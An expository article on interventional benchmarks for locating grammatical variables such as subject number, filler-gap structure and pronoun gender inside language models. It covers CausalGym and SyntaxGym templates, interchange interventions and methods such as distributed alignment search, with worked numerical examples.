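# Testing where language models represent grammar: interventional benchmarks for agreement, filler–gap dependencies and coreference

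## Grammatical variables and what it means to intervene on them

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A model with a good command of English should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and a lower one after "The keys to the cabinets". The two openings differ by a single letter, four words before the verb. The noun next to the verb, "cabinets", is plural in both. In the first opening, making the verb agree with "cabinets" would give the wrong form, "are". Linguists call a noun like this an attractor, meaning that it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number (singular or plural).

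According to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a network that handles subject–verb agreement must at least recognise and store the subject's number, carry that information to the verb's position, and license the matching verb form there. Interventional benchmarks are collections of sentence pairs used to find where in a model these steps happen. A researcher replaces part of the model's internal state on one sentence with the corresponding state from its partner, then checks whether the next word changes the way grammar predicts.

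### The variables

Subject number is a syntactic variable, a grammatical property with a few possible values that determines what may come next. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) contains 29 English tasks on such variables, and the examples below come from that list.

| Variable | Two openings | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Subject number | The guard / guards behind the managers | is / are |
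| Reflexive number | The farmer / farmers behind the actors embarrassed | himself / themselves |
| Pronoun gender | John / Jane walked because | he / she |
| Presence of a filler | I know that / what the uncle grabbed | him / full stop |
| Polarity licensing | The / No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown | some / any |

A reflexive such as "himself" or "themselves" must match a noun, much as a verb must match its subject, but it has its own rule that the noun must be in the same clause. In "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself", "himself" can refer only to the pilot.

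Pronoun gender is a case of coreference, where two expressions refer to the same person. It is a looser test than the others, since "John walked because she" is good English if "she" is somebody else. The task therefore measures a model's default prediction about who the pronoun refers to, and it depends on the usual genders of first names.

A filler is a phrase that has moved to the front of its clause, and the gap is the empty position where a reader interprets it. In "I know what the uncle grabbed", the filler "what" is the thing grabbed, so the object's usual place after the verb must be empty. If "that" replaces "what", the verb needs an object. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) point out that the same kind of dependency occurs in sentences that look rather different, such as "I wonder what the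 lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate".

Negative polarity items are words like "any" and "ever" that, to a first approximation, need a negation above them in the sentence's structure, not merely earlier in the string. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, contrast the grammatical "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" with "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous", which is ungrammatical because "no" is inside the relative clause. Using "any" without a negation is also ungrammatical, whereas using "some" after "No consultant" is only a bit odd.

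### What a behavioural test measures

The oldest way to check whether a model handles such a variable is to look at its output. Researchers call this targeted syntactic evaluation, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the usual criterion: the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical member of a minimal pair. (In this literature the pair is normally one good sentence and one bad one. For interventions, a minimal pair is two good openings that call for different next words.)

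Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, set the pattern with LSTMs, a kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running state. They extracted about 1.35 million sentence openings from Wikipedia, each stopping just before a present-tense verb, and trained an LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It got 0.83% wrong. A baseline network that received only the nouns got under 5% wrong, so roughly 95% of real agreement cases need no syntax. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full LSTM's error rate was around 6%, while the noun-only networks' was 40% or more. An LSTM trained as an ordinary language model, with no labels for number, did worse than chance on the hardest sentences.

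That last result soon turned out not to hold for language models in general. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) found in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* that recurrent networks trained only to predict the next word reliably predicted long-distance agreement in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, even in nonsense sentences where meaning gives no clue.

Grammatically difficult sentences are rare in natural text, so Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, covering agreement, reflexives and polarity items. Their LSTM language model chose the grammatical sentence 94% of the time when the verb directly followed its subject, but only 57% when a prepositional phrase came between them. Human participants scored 85% in the second case. Because the test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, word frequency can affect the result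 as well as grammar. On the simple polarity-item cases, a model that only counts short word sequences was right just 6% of the time, presumably because "no students", in the grammatical sentence, is a rarer phrase than "most students", in the ungrammatical one.

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, scaled the template approach up to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the resulting sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the second complaint, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still comes from the grammar. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about diversity. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language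 Models* (2021) raises a similar worry about agreement tests that use a short list of hand-chosen verbs. With a much wider set of verbs, the models it covers still struggled with agreement on the unlikely ones.

SyntaxGym is the most careful of the behavioural suites for present purposes. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) describes its 34 test suites, each with some 20 to 30 items. The suites compare surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) at the critical word or phrase instead of over the whole sentence, which removes much of the frequency problem. Most items come in four versions, and a model gets credit only if several inequalities hold at once. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020) explains that this stops a model from scoring well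 through, say, a blanket preference for plural verbs.

Yao and colleagues use a two-sided criterion of the same sort. For a pair to count as correct, both of these must hold:

p(is | The key to the cabinet) > p(are | The key to the cabinet)

p(are | The keys to the cabinet) > p(is | The keys to the cabinet)

The difference is large in practice. Very early in training, the models they examined preferred the singular verb regardless of the subject. This preference gives a score of about 50% when sentences are scored one at a time, but it gave under 2% when they were scored in pairs.

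The scores above from 2016 to 2020 come from small models that are weak by current standards, but the method has the same limitation at any model size. A behavioural test compares inputs with outputs, and many different internal procedures can produce the same outputs. A model that always picks the right verb may have stored the subject's number and carried it forward, or it may have combined many local regularities that happen to agree with the rule on every test sentence. Better test items can rule out particular shortcuts, but they can't show what the model does instead. The internals can also change while the scores hardly do. In pythia-1b (one of the Pythia models, an open family with saved copies from throughout training), Yao and colleagues measured agreement accuracy of 99.0% early in training and 94.8% at the end. Between those two points, the part of the network that carries number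 to the verb changed.

### Finding a variable in a state is not finding it in use

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. To build one for grammatical number, researchers collect these states on many sentences, label each state "singular" or "plural", and fit a weighted sum of the state's entries that separates the two groups. If the probe does well on new sentences, grammatical number can be recovered from the state.

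A probe's success in decoding a grammatical variable doesn't show that the model uses that variable. Linzen and colleagues plotted the activity of single units in their LSTM and found one that consistently held the number of the main subject and another that tracked the number of the most recent noun. A probe for the number of the last noun would therefore do very well on this network, even though the network should ignore that information when it meets an attractor. The plots also don't show whether the output depends on the unit that tracks the subject, because the network's verb choice could depend on other units.

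Arora and colleagues point out that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model distinguishes the classes in its later computation. Another difficulty is that the probe itself learns from its training. Warstadt and colleagues raise this objection to classifiers trained on labelled examples to judge whether a sentence is acceptable, because one can't tell what the language model contributed and what the classifier learned from the labels.

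To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, one has to change the information and see what happens.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To intervene on one, it helps to picture it as a grid, with the tokens (words or pieces of words) along the bottom and layers stacked above them. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that at first encodes only the token. Every layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately. Both parts read the current vector at a position and add their result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

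Pythia-1b has 16 layers, so the five tokens of "The key to the cabinet" give 80 states that one could read or overwrite. Each state is a vector of 2,048 numbers.

The residual stream is a good place to intervene because it is a bottleneck. Arora and colleagues observe that anything in the input that influences the output must be present in the residual stream of at least one position at every layer. For example, the residual streams for "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only at the subject before the first layer, and only the last position can affect the verb after the final layer. If the model gets both verbs right, the difference must move from the subject's position to the last position somewhere in the layers between.

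### The interchange intervention

An interchange intervention traces that route. For example, the base, the sentence whose processing we want to change, could be "The key to the cabinet", and the source, which supplies the new value, could be "The keys to the cabinet".

1. Run the model on the source and save the vector at one chosen layer and position.
2. Run the model on the base as far as that layer, and replace its vector at that position with the saved one.
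3. Let the model finish the run as usual, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If the model now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the input still contains "key", then the vector at that site carried information that the verb choice depends on. The idea comes from causal inference, where one establishes that A causes B by setting A and observing B, rather than by observing that the two are correlated.

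The outcomes of some swaps are known in advance. A swap at "The" does nothing, because each position in this type of transformer depends only on itself and earlier positions, and the two sentences are identical up to that point. A swap at the subject before the first layer is the same as typing "keys", and a swap at the last position after the final layer is the same as copying the source's answer. Both always succeed, so we learn nothing from them. Swaps at the sites in between are more informative, because their success shows which positions carry grammatical number by a given layer.

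The intervention makes sense only if both sentences are grammatical, because each must have its own right answer. This is why Arora and colleagues adapted SyntaxGym rather than the much larger BLiMP.

Behind the procedure is a small causal model with two steps. The input sets a variable, and the variable sets the next word. With x for the sentence opening:

N(x) = singular or plural, according to the subject of x

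verb = "is" if N is singular, "are" if N is plural

In the two-step model, we can set N directly. If we run the model on the base but set N to its value in the source, the verb becomes "are". The hypothesis is that some vector in the real network corresponds to N. If so, overwriting that vector should have the same effect on the network as setting N has on the two-step model, consistently across base–source pairs. Relating a simple causal model to a complicated network in this way is called causal abstraction. When the match holds, Arora and colleagues describe the vector as causally aligned with the grammatical feature.

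The two-step model also predicts when a swap should have no effect. Suppose the base is "The key to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinets". N is singular in both, so swapping any site that represents N should leave the verb as "is". If the network instead followed the nearest noun, swapping the site that represents that noun's number would change the verb to "are". Only pairs like this one, for which rival causal models predict different results, provide evidence for one model over another.

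Real networks seldom match the two-step model exactly. A swap usually shifts the odds between "is" and "are" by some amount, so researchers score its effect on a continuous scale. Replacing the whole vector transfers the subject's number along with everything else that differs between the two sentences at that site, including the subject's word form. A narrower intervention changes the base along only one direction in the vector space, which distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from examples.

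### From agreement tests to a shared suite

Researchers began to look for the parts of a network responsible for agreement soon after the first behavioural tests. Yao and colleagues trace this work to Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018 and Lakretz and colleagues in 2019, who identified components for number agreement in LSTMs. Work on transformers followed, and causal methods gradually replaced probes as the standard of evidence. But for years each new method was tested on its own one-off dataset, so nobody could tell which method was better. Meanwhile, psycholinguists had large, careful test suites but rarely looked inside the models. *CausalGym* was an attempt to combine the two by testing seven ways of finding a direction on the same grammatical tasks in Pythia models of different sizes. Boguraev and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both adapted its templates.

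Grammar is unusually well suited to interchange interventions. These are informative only if we know in advance what the output should become, and for agreement we can work this out from the rule. We also need a candidate for the intermediate variable, and linguists have been proposing candidates for decades. Agreement is also useful because, as Yao and colleagues note, its rule is simple to state but classic statistical models cannot capture it, since any number of words can separate the subject from the verb.

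"The right answer" here means the grammatical one, which people don't always give. Marvin and Linzen's participants picked the wrong verb 15% of the time when a prepositional phrase separated it from its subject. Linguistic theory also makes claims that are hard to test from outputs alone. Many theories hold that questions, relative clauses and clefts (sentences like "It was the gazelle that the lion ate") share one underlying filler–gap structure. Boguraev and colleagues point out that most earlier work on whether language models treat these constructions alike was behavioural, with mixed results. With an intervention, one can take the filler's value from a question, put it into a cleft, and see whether the gap appears.

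## Building pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical variable

An interchange intervention needs two grammatical sentence openings that require different next words. Methods that learn how a model encodes a variable need hundreds of such pairs for training, plus a separate set for testing. SyntaxGym covered the relevant grammar, but its test suites were too small, and many of their sentences were deliberately ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues built CausalGym by turning those suites into templates that can generate many pairs.

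### From a SyntaxGym item to a finished pair

Take SyntaxGym's suite on agreement across a prepositional phrase. Every sentence in it follows the same template, divided into regions:

The | subject | preposition | the | second noun | verb | continuation

Each item fills this template in four ways (the asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence):

- The author near the senators is good.
- \*The author near the senators are good.
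- \*The authors near the senator is good.
- The authors near the senator are good.

The conversion then goes like this:

1. Keep only the grammatical sentences. They give a simple rule from input to output: a singular subject calls for "is" and a plural one for "are". The continuation, "good", can go, because the model only has to predict the verb.
2. Treat the regions as slots and pool the words that different items put in each. A subject from one item can now appear with a preposition from another.
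3. Delete by hand any options that would produce doubtful sentences. In a filler–gap template, for example, a verb that can't take an object would spoil the contrast.
4. Pick out the slot that decides the answer, here the subject. Arora and colleagues call it the label variable, and they call the next word the label. Both come in types, here singular and plural.
5. Sample two different types, one for each sentence, and choose a subject and a verb of the right type for each. Say this gives "author" with "is" and "authors" with "are".
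6. Fill every other slot once and use the same word in both sentences, say "near" and "senators".

The result is a complete test case:

base: The author near the senators → is

source: The authors near the senators → are

It is important to use the same second noun in both sentences. In the original item, the grammatical sentences pair "author" with "senators" and "authors" with "senator". The second noun's number therefore predicts the verb as well as the subject's does, but in reverse, and a method could identify the second noun's number instead of the subject's and still get a perfect score. The finished pair has "senators" in both sentences, so that noun can't explain any difference between them.

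As Arora and colleagues state it, the sampling rule doesn't require the two subjects to be forms of the same noun, so it could pair "author" with "guards". Yao and colleagues, who adapted these templates, add that requirement. Their version has 16 subject nouns, six prepositions and 16 second nouns that can each be singular or plural, enough for about 3,000 pairs of openings, not counting the choice of verb.

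### Why not BLiMP, and which tasks survived

BLiMP has far more sentences than SyntaxGym, but each of its pairs consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. Suppose a pair contained "The author near the senators is good" and the same sentence with "are". The two are identical up to the verb, so the model's states before it are identical too, and swapping them does nothing. In other pairs the difference comes earlier, but the ungrammatical sentence has no correct next word to use as the swap's target. Arora and colleagues note that SyntaxGym's format could produce pairs of grammatical sentences with little adaptation.

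Arora and colleagues count 33 suites in SyntaxGym's original release (the paper by Hu and colleagues has 34). They dropped the two on centre embedding because they couldn't generate pairs of grammatical sentences from them, and merged six reflexive suites, which treated the genders separately, into three that combine them. That left 28 suites, and they added a 29th task on pronoun gender ("John walked because he").

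| Family | Tasks | Two openings | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard / guards that the customers hated | is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | The / No consultant that the taxi driver has helped has | never / ever |
| Garden path effects | 6 | While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian | was / for |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | While the / The lawyers lost the plans | they / full stop |
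| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | What the young man did / ate was | make / for |

Licensing covers words that need another word in the right place, including reflexives and polarity items. A garden path sentence tends to mislead readers about its structure. After "While the students dressed", a comma signals that "the comedian" starts a new clause and needs a verb. Without the comma, most readers take the students to be dressing the comedian. The tasks on gross syntactic state test whether a model registers that "While" opens a subordinate clause and that a main clause must follow.

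Some labels are stricter than others. "The guards is" is ungrammatical, but "While the students dressed the comedian was" is grammatical, though hard to read, because a writer may leave out the comma. So the label on the garden path tasks is only the more likely continuation, and a model that splits its probability between "was" and "for" hasn't made a grammatical mistake. All 29 tasks are in English, and every variable has exactly two values.

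### How many pairs, and what "no overlap" means

For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 pairs for training, then doubled the set to 400 by adding each pair again with base and source swapped. Some of the methods they compared, such as linear probes, learn only from the base sentences and their labels, whereas DAS learns from both members of a pair. Without the swap, DAS would have had twice as many sentences to learn from. The swap also balances the labels, because each pair now contributes one base of each type.

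Arora and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for the evaluation set and doubled them to 100 in the same way. They redrew any sentence that already appeared in the training set.

This keeps the training and test sentences separate, but their words still come from the same lists. A method could be trained on "The author near the senators" and "The guard behind the managers", then tested on "The author behind the managers". Success would show that it can handle new combinations of words, but not that it can handle new words. Yao and colleagues test this harder case separately, with 13 subject nouns from outside the original list (such as "lawyer", "nurse" and "priest") and 36 new verb pairs (such as "runs" and "run"). Their main experiments use only forms of "be" and "have" as verbs.

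### Lining up the two sentences

To copy a state from the source into the base, one has to know which positions correspond. The two sentences can differ in length because models split less common words into several tokens. Suppose a model stored "architect" as one token but split "architects" into "architect" and "s". The third token would then be "near" in "The architect near the senators" but "s" in the plural version, and every word after the subject would be one position later in the plural version.

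Arora and colleagues solve this by matching the sentences by region rather than by token position. They intervene at the last token of each region, so "s" in one sentence corresponds to "architect" in the other, and "near" to "near". The last token is the natural choice because it is the first point at which the model has processed the whole region.

Swapping only the last token's state can make the effect look too small when a region is long. If the preposition is "in front of", the swap changes the state at "of" but not at "in" or "front", and later positions can still attend to those two tokens. If their states carry any information about the subject's number, some of the base's value survives the swap.

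Yao and colleagues use only nouns and verbs that are a single token in pythia-1b. Each noun in the base then lines up with exactly one token in the source, and the probability of the answer is a single number. This limits the vocabulary to a small set of common words, and the list needs checking again for any model that splits text differently.

In any design of this kind, it matters that the expected answer is a single token, because a next-token score covers only the first token. In two of the filler–gap templates below, the expected continuation is "the boy", so only "the" is scored, and many other phrases also start with "the".

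### Tasks that the model can't do

A swap can only transfer a distinction that the model makes, so one should check that the model's next-word predictions depend on a variable before looking for where the model stores it.

Small models often fail this check. The smallest model that Arora and colleagues tested, with 14 million parameters, scored below 60% accuracy on 15 of the 29 tasks, where guessing gives 50%. These include all four polarity tasks and five of the six filler–gap tasks. The next smallest, with 31 million parameters, scored below 60% on seven. Average accuracy rises from 62% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

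Arora and colleagues shade the failed tasks grey in their detailed results but still include them in the averages. For a very small model, about half of the 29 tasks in the average are ones it fails. If an intervention has no effect on such a task, we learn nothing about where the model would represent the variable. A large effect is just as hard to interpret. The smallest model was exactly at chance on one of the cleft tasks, yet DAS produced its largest effect in the whole suite on that task.

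### When the grammatical contrast is also a change of word

The sentence openings "I know that the uncle grabbed" and "I know what the uncle grabbed" differ both in whether they contain a filler and in whether the third word is "that" or "what". If swapping activations between them changes the model's predicted next token from "him" to a full stop, the swap may have transferred the information that a filler still needs a gap, or only that the word "what" appeared.

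Agreement has this problem in a milder form. "Author" and "authors" are different words too, but across a list of 16 nouns, the plurals share only their number and, usually, a final "s". In a filler–gap task, the same two words recur in every pair, as do "No" and "The" in the polarity tasks. Sampling more sentences from the same template doesn't help, because each word still always appears with the same grammatical condition.

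To separate them, one needs several ways of expressing the same grammatical value. Boguraev and colleagues provide this with templates for seven constructions, each of which has a version with a gap and a version without one:

| Construction | Two openings | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who / that the man liked | full stop / him |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who / if the man liked | full stop / him |
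| Main-clause question | Who did / Did the man like | question mark / him |
| Cleft | It was the boy / clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Relative clause | The boy who / and the man liked | was / him |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the man liked | was / it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man / the man liked | full stop / the boy |

No single word marks the absence of a gap here. The marker can be "that", "if", "and", "clear" or nothing at all. "Who" appears in five of the seven constructions, but each construction also has an inanimate version, with "what" or "which" in place of "who" and a verb like "built" in place of "liked". Both versions have a one-clause and a two-clause form ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked"), making four templates per construction. All the templates share one sequence of slots, so a researcher can take the model's internal state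 at "the" in a question and put it at "the" in a cleft. If the swap works, it is much less plausible that the model is only detecting the word "what".

The set-up also includes two control tasks, where a filler–gap mechanism should have no effect. One is agreement, in sentences like "The boy / boys that the man liked", followed by "is" or "are". The distance from the contrast to the answer is similar, but both versions contain a relative clause with a gap, so they differ only in number. If a direction learned on questions also changed the verb here, it would be too general to count as a filler–gap mechanism.

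The other control uses the same next words as the first rows of the table, but the choice between them depends on whether the verb is transitive, meaning that it takes an object. "Last night some man ran" can end with a full stop, while "Yesterday that boy liked" needs an object such as "him". This control would catch a direction that just pushes the model towards a full stop. Boguraev and colleagues also vary the earlier words ("Last night" or "Yesterday", "some" or "that", "man" or "boy"), which don't affect which next word is correct, so that there is a difference to swap at every position, as in the real task.

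The answers in all these datasets are listed words, so they are also easy to replace with arbitrary ones. Arora and colleagues do this to test how far a method can make a model give answers that have no grammatical basis.

### Attractors

Even when the second noun is the same within each pair, its number across the dataset matters. In "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", only the first contains an attractor, a noun whose number differs from the subject's. If every second noun were plural, an attractor would appear with every singular subject and no plural one. A method could then detect whether the two nouns differ in number and appear to have found the subject's number.

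Yao and colleagues prevent this in their main template by balancing the numbers of the subject and the second noun across 400 training pairs. Their two relative-clause templates, which they use to test how far a finding extends, are less carefully balanced. All the second nouns are singular, so only plural subjects occur with an attractor.

### Templates or natural text

All the sentence pairs so far come from templates, which produce peculiar sentences, many of them about guards, senators and consultants standing behind one another. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that template sentences differ systematically from natural ones. They say they would like to use natural sentences but find matched pairs hard to get.

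Researchers can vary a template without giving up experimental control. Yao and colleagues insert an adjective before either noun, lengthen the second noun phrase, add an introductory phrase such as "In the park", or put an adverb before the verb. They avoid introductions like "Yesterday" because a time word can itself affect the verb's form. The adverb is the hardest test because the model has to predict the verb after "often" instead of after a noun. The agreement circuit they had identified on the plain template failed on sentences with the adverb, so at least part of what they found depended on the template's sentence structure.

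A more drastic option is to use natural sentences without partners. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, start from the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. Each sentence opening comes with the singular and plural forms of its verb, a label for the subject's number, and a label for whether the most recent other noun in a prepositional phrase is singular, plural or absent. This suits their method, which adjusts the model's state directly until the other verb form becomes more likely, but it rules out an interchange intervention, which needs a second sentence to copy a state from.

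In return, the corpus includes a label for the other noun, so classifiers can be used to check that changing the subject's number leaves the other noun's number unchanged. The two numbers are often correlated in real text, so Khorasani and colleagues train these classifiers on examples selected to make the numbers roughly independent.

They also apply the same check to CausalGym, where it is less convincing. CausalGym has no such label, so they instead record which kind of preposition came last before the answer. This property can only serve as a check if it varies, and some of the templates contain no preposition. On the reflexive task, with sentences like "The farmer that loved the actors embarrassed", all four methods they compare get a perfect score for leaving the preposition undisturbed, presumably because there was none to disturb.

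Another way is to find real sentences and write a partner for each by hand. Yao and colleagues took 80 openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. "The origins of Imagism are" became "The origin of Imagism is", and "The family of four is" became "The families of four are". If the original verb was in the past tense, they changed it to the present, because most English past-tense verbs don't show number.

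These sentences are more varied than any template allows, with subjects such as "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005". But only one member of each pair is natural. People are unlikely to write "The symptom of AML is" about a disease with many symptoms, and nobody had a reason to write "The families of four are". The model's predictions seem to reflect this. The natural log of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong one's averaged 4.29 for the real sentences and 3.75 for their partners. The difference is modest, but a general preference for one verb form can't explain it, because the set has equal numbers of singular and plural originals.

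Writing partner sentences by hand doesn't scale far beyond 80 sentences. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) automates the job for Spanish. Its procedure starts from a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on. For each noun, the procedure copies the sentence, changes the noun's gender or number, and then changes every word that has to agree with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The first article and the adjective change to agree with "programadora", but the second "el" stays because it agrees with "código".

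English is convenient for this work because a contrast can be limited to one word. In "The guard / guards", only the noun changes, because "the" has no plural form. In the Spanish pair, the article, noun and adjective all change. Swapping only the model's state at the noun would leave the masculine article and adjective in place, and the model could still use them to recover the original gender.

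Gender is also usually harder to vary than number. "Puente" ("bridge") is always masculine, so a feminine version of the sentence would need a different noun, and the pair would then differ in more than grammar. Amini and colleagues therefore restrict the gender experiments to animate nouns. They treat pairs like "madre" and "padre" ("mother" and "father") as two forms of one abstract word for a parent.

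Amini and colleagues' procedure leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged even when the result is strange. "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") becomes "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"). They accept such sentences because they break the usual link between grammatical gender and meaning. They argue that templates give biased estimates of a property's effect because they cover so little of the language, and that natural sentences remove this bias. The criticism of templates is fair, but the claim that natural sentences remove the bias is a little strong, because an algorithm produces half of the resulting sentences and their quality depends on a correct parse.

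Still, they have good evidence that natural text without partners is misleading. Probes trained to predict gender from representations of whole sentences were right more than 90% of the time on the original data, but only about 60% of the time, not far above chance, on data that also included the altered sentences. Most of the success on the original data must have come from things that tend to accompany gender in real text, such as giving birth in the example.

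## Finding a direction for the variable and swapping its value

To change a noun's number without copying the rest of the source's state, a researcher has to decide which part of the state encodes number. In CausalGym, that part is always a single direction in the vector space, and the paper compares methods for choosing it.

### The swap, step by step

Write f(b) for the base's state at some layer and position, f(s) for the source's state at the matching site, and a for the direction, a vector with as many entries as the state. The dot product f(b)·a (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is the base's coordinate along a. The one-dimensional interchange replaces this coordinate with the source's:

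new state = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

Here a must have length 1. Real states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the formula works. Let f(b) = (2, 1), f(s) = (−3, 1) and a = (0.6, 0.8).

1. The base's coordinate along a is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
2. The source's coordinate along a is −3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = −1.
3. The coordinate has to fall by 3, so we subtract 3a = (1.8, 2.4) from the base.
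4. The new state is (2 − 1.8, 1 − 2.4) = (0.2, −1.4).

The new state's coordinate along a is 0.2 × 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.8 = −1, the same as the source's. The rest of the base is intact. Along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to a, the base and the new state both have coordinate −1. The source's coordinate along that vector is 3, which the swap does not use. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, all 2,047 coordinates at right angles to a keep the base's values.

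The second entry is 1 in both the base and the source, but it becomes −1.4 after the swap because the direction a has nonzero components along both axes. Neither sentence produces the resulting state. A one-dimensional swap can even change the model's prediction more than replacing the whole vector does, since the rest of the source's state might have shifted the prediction the other way.

If a doesn't have length 1, the formula multiplies the change by the square of a's length. The vector (3, 4) points the same way as (0.6, 0.8) but has length 5, so the change is 25 times too large and the new state is (−43, −59). With (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, the state moves only a quarter of the way. The part at right angles to a stays the same in both cases, so checking that part wouldn't reveal the mistake. This matters in practice because a probe's weights, or the difference between two averages,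 can have any length. The formula from Arora and colleagues is an exact swap only if a has length 1, a condition they don't state beside it. The sign of a makes no difference because a appears twice in the formula, so the swap can be done without knowing which end of the direction is plural.

### Directions rather than neurons

Swapping single neurons, meaning single entries of the vector, would be simpler but can fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show why in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get its two hidden units, then answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8.

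The base, (false, true), gives the units the values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source, (true, true), gives them (0.60, 1.28). We want to change only the first input. Copying the first unit from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false" when it should be "true". The network does have a separate representation of its first input, along the direction (0.94, 0.34), where the base's coordinate is 0 and the source's is 1. Swapping the coordinate along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the answer changes to "true".

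Geiger and colleagues propose a general procedure that rotates the state, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates back. Replacing one coordinate gives the formula above. The length of a needs no separate handling, because rotation preserves the lengths of vectors.

### When one dimension is enough

Every variable in CausalGym has two values by construction. Arora and colleagues argue that one dimension should therefore be enough for each variable, assuming the linear representation hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, models encode concepts as linear subspaces of their states, such as lines or planes.

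To see why this would be enough, suppose that the state for any sentence x has the form

f(x) = r(x) + v(x) a

where v(x) is one of two numbers, depending on whether the subject is singular or plural, and r(x) is at right angles to a and holds everything else. Swapping the coordinate along a then gives r(b) + v(s) a. This is exactly the state the base would have had with the other number.

For any single pair of sentences, the direction from f(b) to f(s) works as well as replacing the whole vector. The hypothesis is nontrivial because the same direction must work for every pair, including pairs that weren't used to find it.

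Swapping a variable's value along a single direction could fail in several ways. A variable with three values, such as gender in German, might need a plane, because three points don't have to lie on a line. A model could also store two copies of grammatical number along different directions, so that a swap along one would leave the two copies in conflict. Or the encoding might not be linear. If the plural states were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the singular states at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no single coordinate would separate them.

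Even for variables with two values, one dimension isn't always enough in practice. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs match or both differ. Their hypothesis was that it computes two yes-or-no variables, one for each pair. In a network with 16 units per layer, swaps with one dimension for each variable gave the predicted output 88% of the time. Two dimensions each gave 97%, and eight each gave 100%, though by then the two subspaces filled the entire layer. (These figures are the best of three runs, on the training swaps.)

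### Seven ways to choose the direction

For a direction to be useful, the base and the source must have different coordinates along it, or the swap does nothing. Changing that coordinate must also change the model's next word. Of CausalGym's seven methods, only DAS uses this second condition to choose the direction a.

| Method | How it obtains a | Data | Uses the model's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
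| DAS | Adjusts a until the swap produces the source's next word | Base–source pairs and the source's next word | Yes |
| Linear probe | Weights of a classifier | Base states with labels | No |
| Difference-in-means | One class's average state minus the other's | Base states with labels | No |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | The same difference, rescaled by the variation within classes | Base states with labels | No |
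| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Direction of greatest variation | Base states without labels | No |
| 2-means | Difference between the centres of two clusters | Base states without labels | No |
| Random vector | Chance | None | No |

DAS starts from a random direction. For each training pair, it runs the model with the swap in place and checks the probability of the source's next word. It then uses the gradient to adjust a so that this probability rises. The model's own weights stay frozen. Formally, DAS looks for the a that minimises

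−Σ log p_a(y_s | b, s)

where p_a is the model's probability after a swap along a, y_s is the source's next word, and the sum is over the training pairs. If a swap raises the probability of "are" from 2% to 50%, for example, that pair's contribution to the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.7.

Because every pair also appears in reverse, a direction that always pushed the model towards "are" would fail on half of the data. To do well, DAS has to find a coordinate that differs between singular and plural sources and also affects the verb. But the loss does not require this to be the coordinate the model itself uses for number, so DAS can succeed where no grammatical mechanism exists.

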